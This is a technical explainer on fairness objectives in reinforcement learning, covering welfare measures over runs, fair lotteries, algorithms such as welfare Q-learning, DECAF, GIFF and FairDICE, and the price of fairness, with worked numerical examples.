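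Any measure based on totals also needs a starting date. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins. If there is one unit per step, maximin on full totals gives Bob the next ten units, which penalises Alice for using what nobody else wanted. If past benefits instead lose 10% of their weight at each step, Alice's weighted total is about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and Bob gets five units in a row before Alice gets another. Whether Bob has a claim to catch up depends on why he was absent. A new arrival may have none, but someone the programme wrongly excluded may have a strong one.

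### Why the usual recursion fails

The recursion behind most reinforcement learning algorithms is the *Bellman equation*, in which V(s) is the value of a state and s′ is the next state:

$$V(s) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

This works because past rewards add the same amount to every option, so they cannot change which one is best. With a nonlinear welfare function, past rewards can affect the choice, as in the earlier example where past benefits of (10, 0) made (0, 10) a fairer addition than (5, 5).

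For the average welfare of returns, Peng and colleagues prove that a recursion still exists if the state also contains the benefits so far, R, and the number of steps left, k. Without discounting, it is

$$V(s, R, k) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s', R + r, k-1)\right], \qquad V(s, R, 0) = W(R)$$

The recursion now applies the welfare function only at the end of the run. At the clinic, if the first person received Monday's unit, then R = (1, 0) on Tuesday. Giving the next unit to the same person leads to W(2, 0) = 0, and giving it to the other leads to W(1, 1) = 1, so the recursion finds the policy of taking turns.

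The best action can also depend on how many steps are left. Peng and colleagues describe a robot taxi that can spend each interval either completing a ride in its current neighbourhood or driving to the other one. It starts in neighbourhood A with three intervals before it must recharge, so it can complete three rides in A, two in B, or one in each. If it drives to B after one ride in A, it still has time to complete a ride there, but if it waits until only one interval is left, it will arrive too late to serve anyone.

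Recording more of the current run does not fix the recursion for the welfare of average returns, because that measure also depends on runs that did not happen. For example, giving both units to the first person after heads is acceptable only if the second person would have received both after tails, which cannot be determined from the current run.

### When memory helps and when randomness helps

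Once the state includes past benefits and the number of steps left, maximising the average welfare of returns is an ordinary decision problem. There is then an optimal policy that uses memory but no randomness. At the clinic, a calendar would be enough for taking turns, but if deliveries sometimes failed, the system would have to record who received the last unit.

The value of memory grows with the number of people. Suppose n people share one unit a day for n days. Without memory or a calendar, the best policy is to draw a name at random each day, and the chance that everyone gets exactly one unit is n!/nⁿ. This is 50% for two people, about 4% for five and 0.04% for ten. The average minimum and the average Nash welfare both equal this chance, while taking turns scores 1 on both. Fan and colleagues give a similar example, in which the expected Nash welfare of memoryless policies shrinks to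 0 as the number of reward entries increases.

When welfare is computed from average returns, a policy without memory may need to choose at random to be fair. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization* (Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan, 2022) gives the example of a scheduler with one resource, two users and only one state. A deterministic policy without memory takes the same action every time, so one user always receives the resource and the other never does. Tossing a coin at each step gives each user the resource half the time on average, which maximizes the paper's objective, the sum of the logarithms of the two users' long-run averages.

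Siddique and colleagues (2020) proved that randomness is also sufficient. For discounted or long-run average rewards, some *stationary* randomised policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, is optimal. In the discounted case, average returns depend only on how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. For any policy, even one that uses memory, some stationary randomised policy matches these frequencies. For example, if two people take turns forever and γ = 0.9, the one who starts gets 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 52.6%, of the discounted benefit. Choosing this person with probability 52.6% at every step gives each person the same average return as taking turns.

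This is compatible with a later result that seems to contradict it. Siddique and colleagues (2026) report that policies that take past rewards into account improve fairness, and they too define the objective as the welfare of average returns. But their proposition states only that the best history-dependent policy does *at least as well* as any stationary one, which must be true because a policy with access to the past can ignore it. Their proof compares the history-dependent policy with a stationary policy that maximises the welfare of future rewards alone, which need not be the best stationary policy. Their worked example, the choice between adding (0, 10) and (5, 5), scores the totals of a single run, so it illustrates the average welfare of returns, not the welfare of average returns.

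In their experiments, the version with memory achieved higher welfare scores than the one without. However, both versions chose actions deterministically, and memory lets a deterministic policy alternate when it otherwise could not. The earlier lemma covers memoryless policies only if they can randomise. The same distinction appears in the clinic, where taking turns instead of using fresh tosses leaves the welfare of average returns at 1 but raises the average welfare of returns from 1/2 to 1.

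### The best policy can depend on where it starts

With an ordinary reward, a policy that is best from the first state of a run remains best from every state it reaches. Siddique and colleagues (2020) use a three-state example to show that this can fail for the welfare of average returns. The first two states each offer two actions, Up and Down, and the third ends the run. The generalized Gini weights are 5/9 for the worse-off user and 4/9 for the better-off one. The following rewards, chosen here for illustration, reproduce the pattern:

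| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |

From state 1, choosing Up twice gives (4, 4), which scores 4, while Up followed by Down gives (6, 2), which scores 3.78. Starting with Down scores at most 3, so the best plan is Up in both states. But in a run that starts in state 2, Down is better, scoring 2 against 1.78 for Up. A system that followed the first plan but reconsidered on reaching state 2, counting only future benefits, would therefore switch to Down.

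Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. Designers have to specify the starting conditions as part of the objective, because a policy trained on runs that begin with an empty hospital may not be the fairest one for a hospital that is already full. Siddique and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears for long-run average rewards if the system can always get from any recurring state to any other, since the first few steps then have no effect on the average.

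### The dispute over single runs and averages

In *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) argue that a system should be fair in every run, and that existing methods ensure fairness only over many runs. Their example is a fleet of vehicles that delivers scarce supplies to several types of household, where each type should get the same proportion every time. The workshop version of the paper adds the example of power plants that must supply every neighbourhood of a city each day.

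In one of their examples, with numbers in place of the symbols, two people have received (0, 10) so far. A safe action brings them to (10, 10). A risky one brings them to either (0, 20) or (20, 1) with equal chances, for an average of (10, 10.5). If the welfare function is the product, the risky action scores slightly higher on the welfare of average returns, at 105 against 100, but the safe action scores far higher on the average welfare of returns, at 100 against 10. Under the first measure, an extra half unit on average for one person outweighs extreme inequality in every run.

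Another of these examples shows the main drawback of judging each run separately. The safer action leads to (5, 2) or (3, 4) and the riskier one to (8, 0) or (1, 7), again with equal chances. The average products are 11 and 3.5, so the average welfare of returns is higher for the safer action. But both people do better on average under the riskier one, which gives them (4.5, 3.5) instead of (4, 3). If they had to choose before knowing the result, and cared only about their own average benefit, they would both choose the riskier action. Chouaki and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with Pareto optimality. They suggest comparing policies by *stochastic dominance* instead, which takes into account the chances of reaching each level of benefit, not only the averages.

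The average welfare of returns combines an attitude to inequality with an attitude to risk. Suppose one policy always gives two people (3, 3), and another gives them (5, 5) or (1, 1) with equal chances. Both people always receive the same return, so the policies differ only in risk. Three forms of Nash welfare that rank outcomes identically when there is no risk now rank the policies differently. The average product is higher for the gamble (13 against 9), which is possible because the product is not concave. The average geometric mean is 3 for both policies, and the average sum of logarithms is higher for the safe policy (about 2.2 against 1.6). Under the welfare of average returns, the two policies tie whichever form the designer uses.

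*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues instead that a system must maximise the welfare of average returns, because the welfare function is nonlinear and so maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness. This reason is weak, since the nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ but not why either is fairer.

The paper's own method also favors fairness in each run over fairness on average. Its reward for each action is the change in the welfare of the totals so far, W(R + r) − W(R), much like the fairness term in Kumar and Yeoh's reward. The expected sum over a run is therefore the average welfare of returns, up to a constant. The paper treats this as equivalent to the welfare of average returns, which is true if W is linear or the totals do not vary between runs, but not in general. For example, fresh coin tosses at the clinic score 1/2 on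 the average welfare of returns and 1 on the welfare of average returns. In the experiments, the researchers averaged the returns before applying the welfare function, so they evaluated the system on a different objective from the one they trained it on.

Much of the disagreement is about whether later runs can compensate people for earlier ones. If the same households receive deliveries every week and can store them, their yearly total matters most, and it is close to a multiple of the weekly average. Peng and colleagues similarly accept calculating welfare from average returns when decisions are repeated. But a surplus of electricity on Wednesday does not make up for a blackout on Tuesday, and a patient who dies in one run gains nothing from the next. In the ventilator study, each group has different members in each run, so equal group averages may do little for the people who were in the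 unlucky run.

### Is a fair lottery enough?

Sometimes no policy can make the outcome equal. If two patients each need the only ventilator to survive, the smaller benefit is 0 in every run. Maximin on the average welfare of returns therefore gives a fair draw the same score, 0, as always choosing the first patient. Maximin on the welfare of average returns scores the draw higher, because the draw gives each patient an average benefit of 1/2, while always choosing the first patient leaves the second with 0.

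The economist Peter Diamond raised this problem in 1967, in a comment on Harsanyi's 1955 paper. Harsanyi had assumed that society's ranking of risky options should obey the same axioms as a rational individual's. It follows that if giving a good to A is as desirable as giving it to B, a coin toss between them is equally desirable. Diamond thought the toss was better than giving the good to A because it gives B "a fair shake". He was objecting to the utilitarian sum, but his objection applies equally to the average welfare of returns under any impartial welfare function. Such a function gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, so a toss between them has the same average score as either one.

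Harsanyi replied in *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions* (1975) that ethical choices are not exempt from the axioms of rational choice. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome kept both the axioms and the preference for the toss by arguing that losing a fair draw and being passed over are different outcomes, because being passed over includes an unfairness. For a learning system, this would mean recording what chance each person had as well as what they received, and then deciding how much benefit a fair chance is worth.

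Another difficulty is sticking to the result of a toss. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who has one treat and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. When Benjamin loses, he points out that she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another toss. Machina's answer is that Benjamin has already had his chance. A system that maximised the welfare of average future returns afresh at each step would toss again every time. To honour a draw, it needs to store the result and treat it as binding.

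An opposing objection is that a fair lottery can still produce an unequal result. Suppose one policy saves either both of two patients or neither, with equal chances, and another always saves exactly one, chosen by a coin toss. Each patient has a 50% chance of being saved under both policies, so the welfare of average returns is the same. With maximin, the average welfare of returns is 1/2 for the first policy and 0 for the second, because both patients always have the same outcome under the first. Whether the first policy is better is debatable, since it also risks losing both patients.

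Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler argued in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997) that neither order of averaging captures everything people care about. The simplest compromise is a weighted average of the two scores. With equal weights, the clinic's four policies score 0 for giving the first person both units, 1/2 for a single toss, 3/4 for fresh tosses and 1 for taking turns. This ranking is consistent with both Diamond's preference for a fair chance and the view that an equal result is better still. A system that optimizes the weighted average generally needs both memory and randomness, and its designer has to decide how much weight to give a fair chance relative to a fair result.

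## How does a system learn a policy for both goals?

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms learn from one number per step. That number could be a weighted sum of people's rewards, but fixed weights can fail to select a fair allocation. Several of the methods below therefore change the weights as people's positions change. Others add a separate reward for fairness, and one result shows that maximising the plain total is enough for some problems.

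Many of these methods build on *Q-learning*, which stores an estimated Q-value for every action in every state and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state and η is the learning rate. If the current estimate is 5, the step brings a reward of 2, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 4, and γ = 0.9, then the updated target is 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. With η = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 5.6, which gives 5.06. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random in case it is better. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

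### Vector estimates with a record of the past

In the *welfare Q-learning* of Fan and colleagues, each Q(s, a) is a vector with one entry per person. The system also keeps a record, R, of the discounted benefits each person has received so far in the run. At step t, counting from zero, it does the following:

1. Choose the action with the highest W(R + γᵗQ(s, a)), where W is the welfare function, or occasionally a random action.
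2. Observe the vector reward r and the next state s′, and find the action a* with the highest W(γQ(s′, a*)).
3. Move every entry of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
4. Add γᵗr to R.

Step 1 includes the rewards people have already received, but step 2 does not. Suppose two people have received (6, 1) so far, and the system can add either (3, 3) or (1, 5). If W is the product and there is no discounting, the totals (9, 4) score 36 and (7, 6) score 42, so step 1 chooses (1, 5). Step 2 would compare only the products of the new rewards, 9 and 5, and copy (3, 3) into the table. The stored vectors therefore describe a policy that leaves out past rewards, which is not the policy the system follows. Fan and colleagues treat these vectors as a lower bound on what can be achieved and do not guarantee that the resulting policy is the best one.

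The recursion of Peng and colleagues avoids this mismatch by including past benefits in the state, but it needs a separate value for every combination of past totals. Welfare Q-learning needs only one vector for each state and action. Some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable, because Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the highest average Nash welfare in every problem. Their proof treats dividing indivisible items as a decision process in which the system assigns one item per step. Computer scientists already knew that dividing such items to maximize Nash welfare is hard even to approximate.

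Fan and colleagues also present a proof that the estimates converge. It relies on a lemma that applying the update to any two tables brings them closer together, but this is false when two actions nearly tie. For example, (1, 4) and (2, 2) both have a product of 4. A tiny change in either vector determines which one the update copies, so two almost identical tables can produce very different results. The proof therefore does not establish that the method always converges, though the method did find policies with high Nash welfare in two simulated tasks. In one of them, it learned more slowly as the number of people grew.

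### Weights that follow the ranking

*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly. They estimate how a small change in each of its parameters, θ, would affect the objective, then move the parameters in the direction that improves it. Siddique and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to the generalized Gini function. If $J_i$ is user i's average return, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, G_w(J) = \sum_i w_{\text{rank}(i)}\, \nabla_\theta J_i$$

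where the user with the lowest average return has rank 1 and so gets the largest weight.

Suppose two users have average returns of 10 and 4, and the weights are 0.2 for the better-off user and 0.8 for the worse-off one. A policy change that raised the first user's average by 3 and lowered the second's by 1 would raise the mean, but the weighted change is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the system moves the policy in the opposite direction. If the second user later overtakes the first, the weights swap.

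The system runs its current policy, and a second network, the *critic*, estimates each user's return from the starting states. The system sorts these estimates, assigns the weights and makes an otherwise standard policy update. Siddique and colleagues did this with two common algorithms, A2C and PPO. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, which is useful because two users with nearly equal estimates can repeatedly swap weights. The critic also has to be accurate, since a wrong ranking gives the largest weight to the wrong user.

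The same approach works for any smooth welfare function. Each person's weight is then the rate at which welfare rises with that person's average return. For the sum of logarithms, the weight is 1 divided by the average return, so people with average returns of 10 and 4 get weights of 0.1 and 0.25.

This method optimises the welfare of average returns and can learn randomised policies, which that objective may require. Siddique and colleagues also adapted a deep Q-network, which predicts a vector and chooses the next action by the Gini score of r + γQ(s′, a′). This version is deterministic and does not record benefits from earlier steps. It also applies the Gini function to each sampled next state before averaging, so they describe it as optimising a lower bound on the intended objective.

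### Training for the worst-off

Using the minimum directly in Q-learning can leave the system with almost nothing to learn from. Park, Byeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with two types of item to collect (*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). If all estimates start at zero, the smaller estimate stays at zero until the system has found both types, which rarely happens early in training.

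Their own method trains a set of weights alongside the policy. The smallest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, so the maximin objective can be rewritten as

$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi) = \min_w \max_\pi \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$$

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The equality holds if the policy can randomise. For any fixed weights, finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The search over weights then looks for those that make the best achievable weighted return as low as possible.

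The algorithm alternates between the two problems. It trains a Q-network on the weighted reward, then makes several copies of the network. It gives each copy slightly different reward weights and one training update, and estimates the return each could achieve. A linear regression on these estimates shows how the return changes with each reward weight. The algorithm moves the reward weights in the direction that lowers the return, adjusts them so that they still add up to 1, and repeats the cycle.

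This shifts weight towards people with low returns, because the slope for each person is roughly that person's average return. Suppose two people each have a weight of 0.5, and their slopes are 8 and 4. With a step size of 0.05, the weights fall to 0.1 and 0.3. Adding 0.3 to each makes them sum to 1 again, giving 0.4 and 0.6. In a simulated road junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, Park and colleagues found that the system learned weights of 0.43 and 0.30 for those directions and 0.15 and 0.12 for the east and west.

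The right weights are still not enough to find the right policy. In another of their examples, three actions give two people (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and the best policy chooses each of the first two half the time. With equal weights, the first two actions and any mixture of them all score 1.5, so the score doesn't favor this mixture, as in the earlier coin-flip case.

Park and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is the size of the bonus, so actions with equal scores get equal probabilities. In the example, a small bonus (τ = 0.1) produces a nearly optimal mixture, with probabilities of 49.8% for each of the first two actions and an average benefit of 1.498 for each person. A larger bonus (τ = 0.5) makes the system take the third action more often,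 which lowers each person's average to 1.42.

### A separate reward for fairness

A designer who may later want to change the trade-off between total benefit and fairness has a reason to keep the two separate during training. *DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) does this for systems in which several *agents*, such as drivers or households, compete for limited resources. Each agent estimates the value of each action it could take. A central allocator then assigns exactly one action to each agent, which may be to receive nothing, by choosing the combination with the highest total estimated value that stays within supply.

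The objective is (1 − β)U + βF, where U is the total benefit at the end of a run and F is a fairness score for the agents' final totals. In the main experiments, F is the negative of the variance of those totals. Since F applies to the whole run, the method turns it into a reward for each step by taking the change in F since the previous step. The same researchers handled fairness similarly in their work on past-discounting.

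The system then has to divide this reward among n agents. It can split it equally, or use a formula suited to the fairness measure. For variance, agent i's share is

$$r_{f,i} = -\frac{1}{n}(z_i' - \bar{z}')^2 + \frac{1}{n}(z_i - \bar{z})^2$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the agent's totals before and after the step, and $\bar{z}$ and $\bar{z}'$ are the averages across agents. To predict its share, an agent therefore needs to know the average total as well as its own, but not the total of every other agent.

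Let $r_u$ be the agent's benefit from the step, o and o′ its observations before and after, and a′ the action the allocator would assign next. DECAF has three versions, which differ in the prediction errors (δ) they train on:

- **Joint optimisation** trains one estimator on a weighted reward:

$$\delta = (1-\beta)r_u + \beta r_f + \gamma Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)$$

- **Split optimisation** trains separate estimators for benefit and fairness, and the allocator uses $(1-\beta)Q_u + \beta Q_f$:

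$$\delta_u = r_u + \gamma Q_u(o',a') - Q_u(o,a), \qquad \delta_f = r_f + \gamma Q_f(o',a') - Q_f(o,a)$$

- **Fair-only optimisation** takes an existing benefit estimator, $U^*$, as given. It trains only $Q_f$, using the same $\delta_f$, and the allocator uses $(1-\beta)U^* + \beta Q_f$.

### One decision, worked through

Suppose agent A has received 5 units of benefit so far and agent B has received 2, so the variance of their totals is 2.25. The system has one item to give, which would bring A 3 units or B 1 unit. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume only this step counts (γ = 0).

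| Recipient | Benefit | New totals | New variance | Change in fairness | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.2 | Score, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | (8, 2) | 9 | −6.75 | 2.025 | 1.05 | 0.075 |
| B | 1 | (5, 3) | 1 | +1.25 | 1.025 | 1.05 | 1.075 |

The score for A is 3(1 − β) − 6.75β, and the score for B is (1 − β) + 1.25β. They are equal at β = 0.2, so the allocator gives the item to A when β is below 0.2 and to B when β is above it.

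The flip point depends on the unit of measurement, because variance is in squared units. If every benefit and past total were twice as large, the same choice would flip at β = 1/9. A given β therefore does not represent the same concern for fairness in different tasks.

The example also shows why the designer can change β after training in the split version. If B gets the item, B's benefit is 1 and its share of the fairness reward is 0.625. A joint estimator trained at β = 0.3 learns only the combined value, 0.8875. If the designer later prefers β = 0.1, the value should be 0.9625, but the joint estimator does not store the two parts needed to calculate it. The split version stores 1 and 0.625 separately, so the allocator can combine them with any weight.

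When future steps count, this flexibility is limited because the estimators' predictions may be wrong after a large change in β. The next action a′ depends on the β used in training, so both estimators predict what will happen under that β. Kumar and Yeoh tested this limit in a simulation where agents that collect resources become faster at collecting more. Three split models, trained at widely spaced values of β, reproduced nearly the whole range of trade-offs. The fair-only version can have a more serious problem, because its benefit estimator comes from a system that may never have encountered the situations that fair allocations create.

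Kumar and Yeoh prove two theorems about the split version. Raising β never reduces the fairness gain from the current step, and a large enough β always selects the fairest available allocation for that step. In the example, the score for A minus the score for B is 2 − 10β, so the choice can change only once as β rises. Both theorems assume perfect estimates and a discount factor of zero, so they do not cover fairness over a run. The experiments showed the same general pattern with future rewards included.

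### Adjusting a system without retraining it

*GIFF*, the method in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, adjusts the Q-values of a system trained for total benefit before the allocator chooses, so it needs no fairness training. For each action an agent could take, GIFF adds the Q-value to that agent's past total, leaves everyone else's total unchanged and calculates how much fairness would improve, which is called the *fairness gain*, ΔF. Because GIFF uses the Q-value instead of the immediate reward, the gain reflects expected future benefits.

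The fairness gain alone can fail when fairness is measured by a welfare function, which rises whenever anyone benefits. The paper illustrates this with a job that only one agent can hold at a time. Before another agent can take over, the holder has to leave and earn nothing for that step. Suppose the holder has a total of 20, another agent has 5, and one more turn is worth 1. If welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the agents' totals, staying raises it by ln(21/20) = 0.049 and leaving raises it by 0, so the holder would never leave, even at β = 1.

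GIFF therefore compares each agent's gain with the average gain if the other agents who could take the same action did so instead. In full, the adjusted value is

$$Q^{\text{GIFF}} = (1-\beta)Q + \beta\left[\Delta F + \delta\,(\Delta F - \Delta F_{\text{others}})(Q - Q_{\min})\right]$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is the value of the agent's worst action and δ, which here is a setting and not an error, controls the strength of the correction. If the other agent had the job, welfare would improve by ln(6/5) = 0.182. The difference is −0.134, so with δ = 0.5 the holder's fairness term falls from 0.049 to about −0.018. At β = 1, leaving now scores higher than staying.

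In the earlier choice between A and B, GIFF without the correction would switch from A to B at β = 0.2, like DECAF. The correction with δ = 0.1 lowers A's fairness term from −6.75 to −9.15 and raises B's from 1.25 to 2.05, so GIFF switches at about β = 0.15 instead.

GIFF calculates each agent's fairness gain as if only that agent benefited, then adds up the gains, even though several agents may benefit at once. Suppose two agents have equal totals and each receives one unit. The variance does not change, but the sum is −0.5 because each calculation leaves out the other agent's unit. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* proves that this sum never exceeds the true improvement when fairness is measured by α-fairness, the generalized Gini function, negative variance or the minimum. It also proves that raising β never lowers the sum for a given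 decision. Both proofs assume exact Q-values and no negative benefits. The second proof also leaves out the correction, so it applies only when δ = 0. Even then, the true improvement can fall as β rises, except under α-fairness, where the sum is exact.

### Learning from records alone

Learning by trial and error requires either a good simulator or people to experiment on. A system can instead learn from a fixed set of records, but a policy that departs far from them depends on guesses about actions that nobody took. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, address this by maximising

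$$\sum_i u(J_i) - c\,D(d \,\|\, d_{\text{data}})$$

where u is a strictly concave function such as the logarithm, d is how often the new policy would take each action in each state, $d_{\text{data}}$ is how often this happens in the records, and D measures the difference. The weight c keeps the policy close to the data. The paper calls it β, although it has nothing to do with equity, which comes from the shape of u.

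The method trains a value ν(s) for each state and a weight $\mu_i$ for each person by minimising

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[c f^*\!\left(\frac{e}{c}\right)\right] + \sum_i u^*(-\mu_i), \qquad e = \sum_i \mu_i r_i + \gamma\nu(s') - \nu(s)$$

Here e measures how much better a recorded action turned out than expected, given the current weights. The function f* is a transformed version of the function that defines D, and u* is a transformed version of the welfare function. At the minimum, each person's weight is the rate at which welfare rises with their average return, as in the policy gradient method.

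The new policy imitates the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those with a high e. If D is based on squared differences, each action's weight is 1 + e/c, or zero if that is negative. With c = 1, an action with e = 0.5 counts 1.5 times as much as it does in the data, and an action with e = −1 does not count.

An example from the paper shows how closeness to the data also helps to select a policy. One action gives two people returns of 1 and 4, the other gives them 3 and 1, and the aim is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of their average returns. Ignoring the data, the best policy takes the first action 58.3% of the time, for average returns of 1.83 and 2.75. The corresponding weights are 0.545 and 0.364. With these weights fixed, both actions score exactly 2, so the weights again don't determine how often to take each action. If the first action makes up 70% of the records and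 c = 1, there is a single best policy, which takes that action 66.1% of the time. The data term plays the same role here as the entropy bonus in maximin training.

FairDICE requires a welfare function that sums a strictly concave score for each person. This includes α-fairness with α above 0 but excludes the generalized Gini function and the exact minimum. The results also depend on the choice of c and the quality of the data. Kim and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, randomly generated problems and simulated robots, where the entries included speed and energy use. These experiments do not show how well it would learn from real health records.

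### Large populations with a shared budget

Suppose a health programme supports ten people, each of whom can be in one of three conditions. The group has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible states, and the number triples with each additional person. If the people affect one another only by competing for the same budget, a *weakly coupled Markov decision process* can model each person separately and limit the total resources that their actions use.

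*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a problem becomes much simpler if everyone is interchangeable, meaning that everyone has the same possible states and actions, the same chances of moving between states, the same rewards and the same use of resources. Any combination of starting conditions must also be just as likely if people swap places. People can still be in different conditions at any moment.

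Suppose a policy gives two interchangeable people average returns of 8 and 4. If the system swaps their labels with a probability of one half before it begins, each can expect 6. The total is still 12, but with Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, welfare rises from 4.8 to 6. Swapping labels in this way can even out any policy without reducing the total. The fairest policy is therefore one that maximises total benefit while treating labels as irrelevant, and the designer can find it with an ordinary utilitarian algorithm.

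If each person either receives help or does not, one option is a *Whittle index* policy. It scores each person based on their condition and helps those with the highest scores. The score is roughly the penalty for helping now that would make helping and waiting equally worthwhile. These policies are fast but not always optimal.

For more complex problems, the system can record only how many people are in each condition. This reduces the 59,049 states in the example to 66. A neural network then outputs how many people in each condition should receive each action. If the output is to call three of ten people in the same condition, the system must pick those three at random. Always calling the first three on the list would bring the same total benefit but would not be fair.

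In 2026, Tu and colleagues extended the result to cases like their taxi model, where the objective is the company's expected return plus λ times the drivers' welfare. If the drivers are interchangeable and the company's results do not depend on which driver does what, the drivers' average return can replace their welfare in the objective. This works for any welfare function that is concave, impartial, never falls when people gain, and equals each person's return when all returns are the same. The choice among these functions then does not matter, but λ still does, because it weights the drivers' interests against the company's.

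The result applies only to the welfare of average returns, so a policy that tossed a coin once and favoured the winner for a whole run could count as fair. The simplification also fails when some people need more resources than others to gain the same benefit, and these cases raise the hardest questions about fairness. In the ventilator data, for example, the average time on a ventilator differed between ethnic groups.

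### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends partly on what the designer wants to make fair. Welfare Q-learning and DECAF both score the totals in each run, so they suit cases where later runs cannot compensate people for earlier ones. Policy gradients, maximin training, FairDICE and the symmetry result concern average returns across runs. The other main considerations are whether the system can experiment, whether a trained system already exists, and how many people the system serves.

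| Method | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare Q-learning | Few enough states and actions for a table, and a record of past rewards | Small problems in which each run should be fair |
| Gini policy gradient | New experience for each update, and accurate estimates of each user's return | Large or continuous problems in which the policy may need to randomise |
| Maximin training | Several network copies per update, and a carefully chosen entropy bonus | A few people or groups, with priority to the worst-off |
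| DECAF, joint | A fixed β, a central allocator and a way to divide the fairness reward | A trade-off that the designer has already settled |
| DECAF, split | The same, with two estimators but no fixed β | A trade-off that may change after training |
| DECAF, fair-only | A trusted benefit estimator and further training for fairness | An existing system whose benefit estimates should stay unchanged |
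| GIFF | Accurate Q-values and past totals | An existing system that the designer cannot retrain |
| FairDICE | Records that include good decisions, and a strictly concave welfare function | Settings where experimenting would be unsafe or expensive |
| Symmetry reduction | Interchangeable people and random selection between them | Large populations with a shared budget |

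## How much total benefit does equity cost?

Whichever method a designer uses, a fairer policy may bring less benefit in total. The standard measure of this loss is the *price of fairness*. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, defined it as the share of the greatest possible total that a fair allocation gives up:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{greatest possible total} - \text{total under the fair allocation}}{\text{greatest possible total}}$$

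In the running example, X = (10, 2) has the greatest total, 12. Nash welfare selects Y = (7, 4), whose total of 11 is 1/12, or 8.3%, lower than X's. Maximin selects Z = (5, 5), whose total of 10 is 16.7% lower than X's.

A fair allocation can at best match the greatest possible total benefit. In practice, researchers often do not know that maximum, so they compare a fair policy with current practice or with a trained system that falls short of it. Fairness can then seem to leave the total unchanged or even raise it.

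### Worst-case bounds

Bertsimas and colleagues calculated how high the price can rise when n people share a resource. For proportional fairness, which here means maximising Nash welfare, it is at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n} - 1}{n}$$

and for maximin it is at most

$$1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

| Number of people | Proportional fairness | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
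| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

A simple case reaches the two-person limit on the share of total benefit lost under maximin. Suppose that either person could have at most 100 units, that the greatest total comes from (100, 50), and that each further unit for the second person takes 2 from the first. The maximin allocation is (66.7, 66.7), which lowers the total from 150 to 133.3, a loss of 11.1%. Maximizing Nash welfare keeps the allocation at (100, 50), where the product is 5,000 instead of 4,444, so none of the total is lost.

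The formula for proportional fairness is exact only when n is a square number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the limit on the loss for two people from 8.6% to 6.7%. The loss reaches 6.7% if, for example, the second person gains about 0.73 units for each unit the first gives up. Maximizing Nash welfare then changes their benefits from (100, 26.8) to (68.3, 50), and the total falls from 126.8 to 118.3.

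The bounds grow with n because helping one person can take benefits from many others at once. Bertsimas and colleagues showed this with communication networks. Suppose a network has two links in a row, each with a capacity of one unit. Each link has one local customer who needs only that link, and one long-distance customer needs both. Serving only the local customers gives a total of 2. Maximin gives all three customers half a unit, so the total is 1.5 and the price of fairness is 25%.

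Now suppose there are five links, five local customers and four long-distance customers who need every link. Serving only the local customers gives a total of 5. Under maximin, five customers share each link and everyone gets 0.2, so the total is 1.8 and the price is 64%, the upper limit for nine people. Each unit for a long-distance customer now takes one unit from each of five local customers instead of two, and there are more long-distance customers. Nash welfare gives each local customer 5/9 and each long-distance customer 1/9, at a price of 36%.

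### When the bounds apply

The formulas assume that everyone could get the same maximum benefit if the allocation favoured them alone. The running example doesn't meet this assumption, since the first person can have up to 10 units and the second only 5, so maximin's price of 16.7% can exceed the two-person limit of 11.1%. If the numbers represent only each person's own preferences, a designer can rescale them to make the maxima equal. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that this is not possible when the numbers measure something specific, such as years of healthy life, hours of delay or money.

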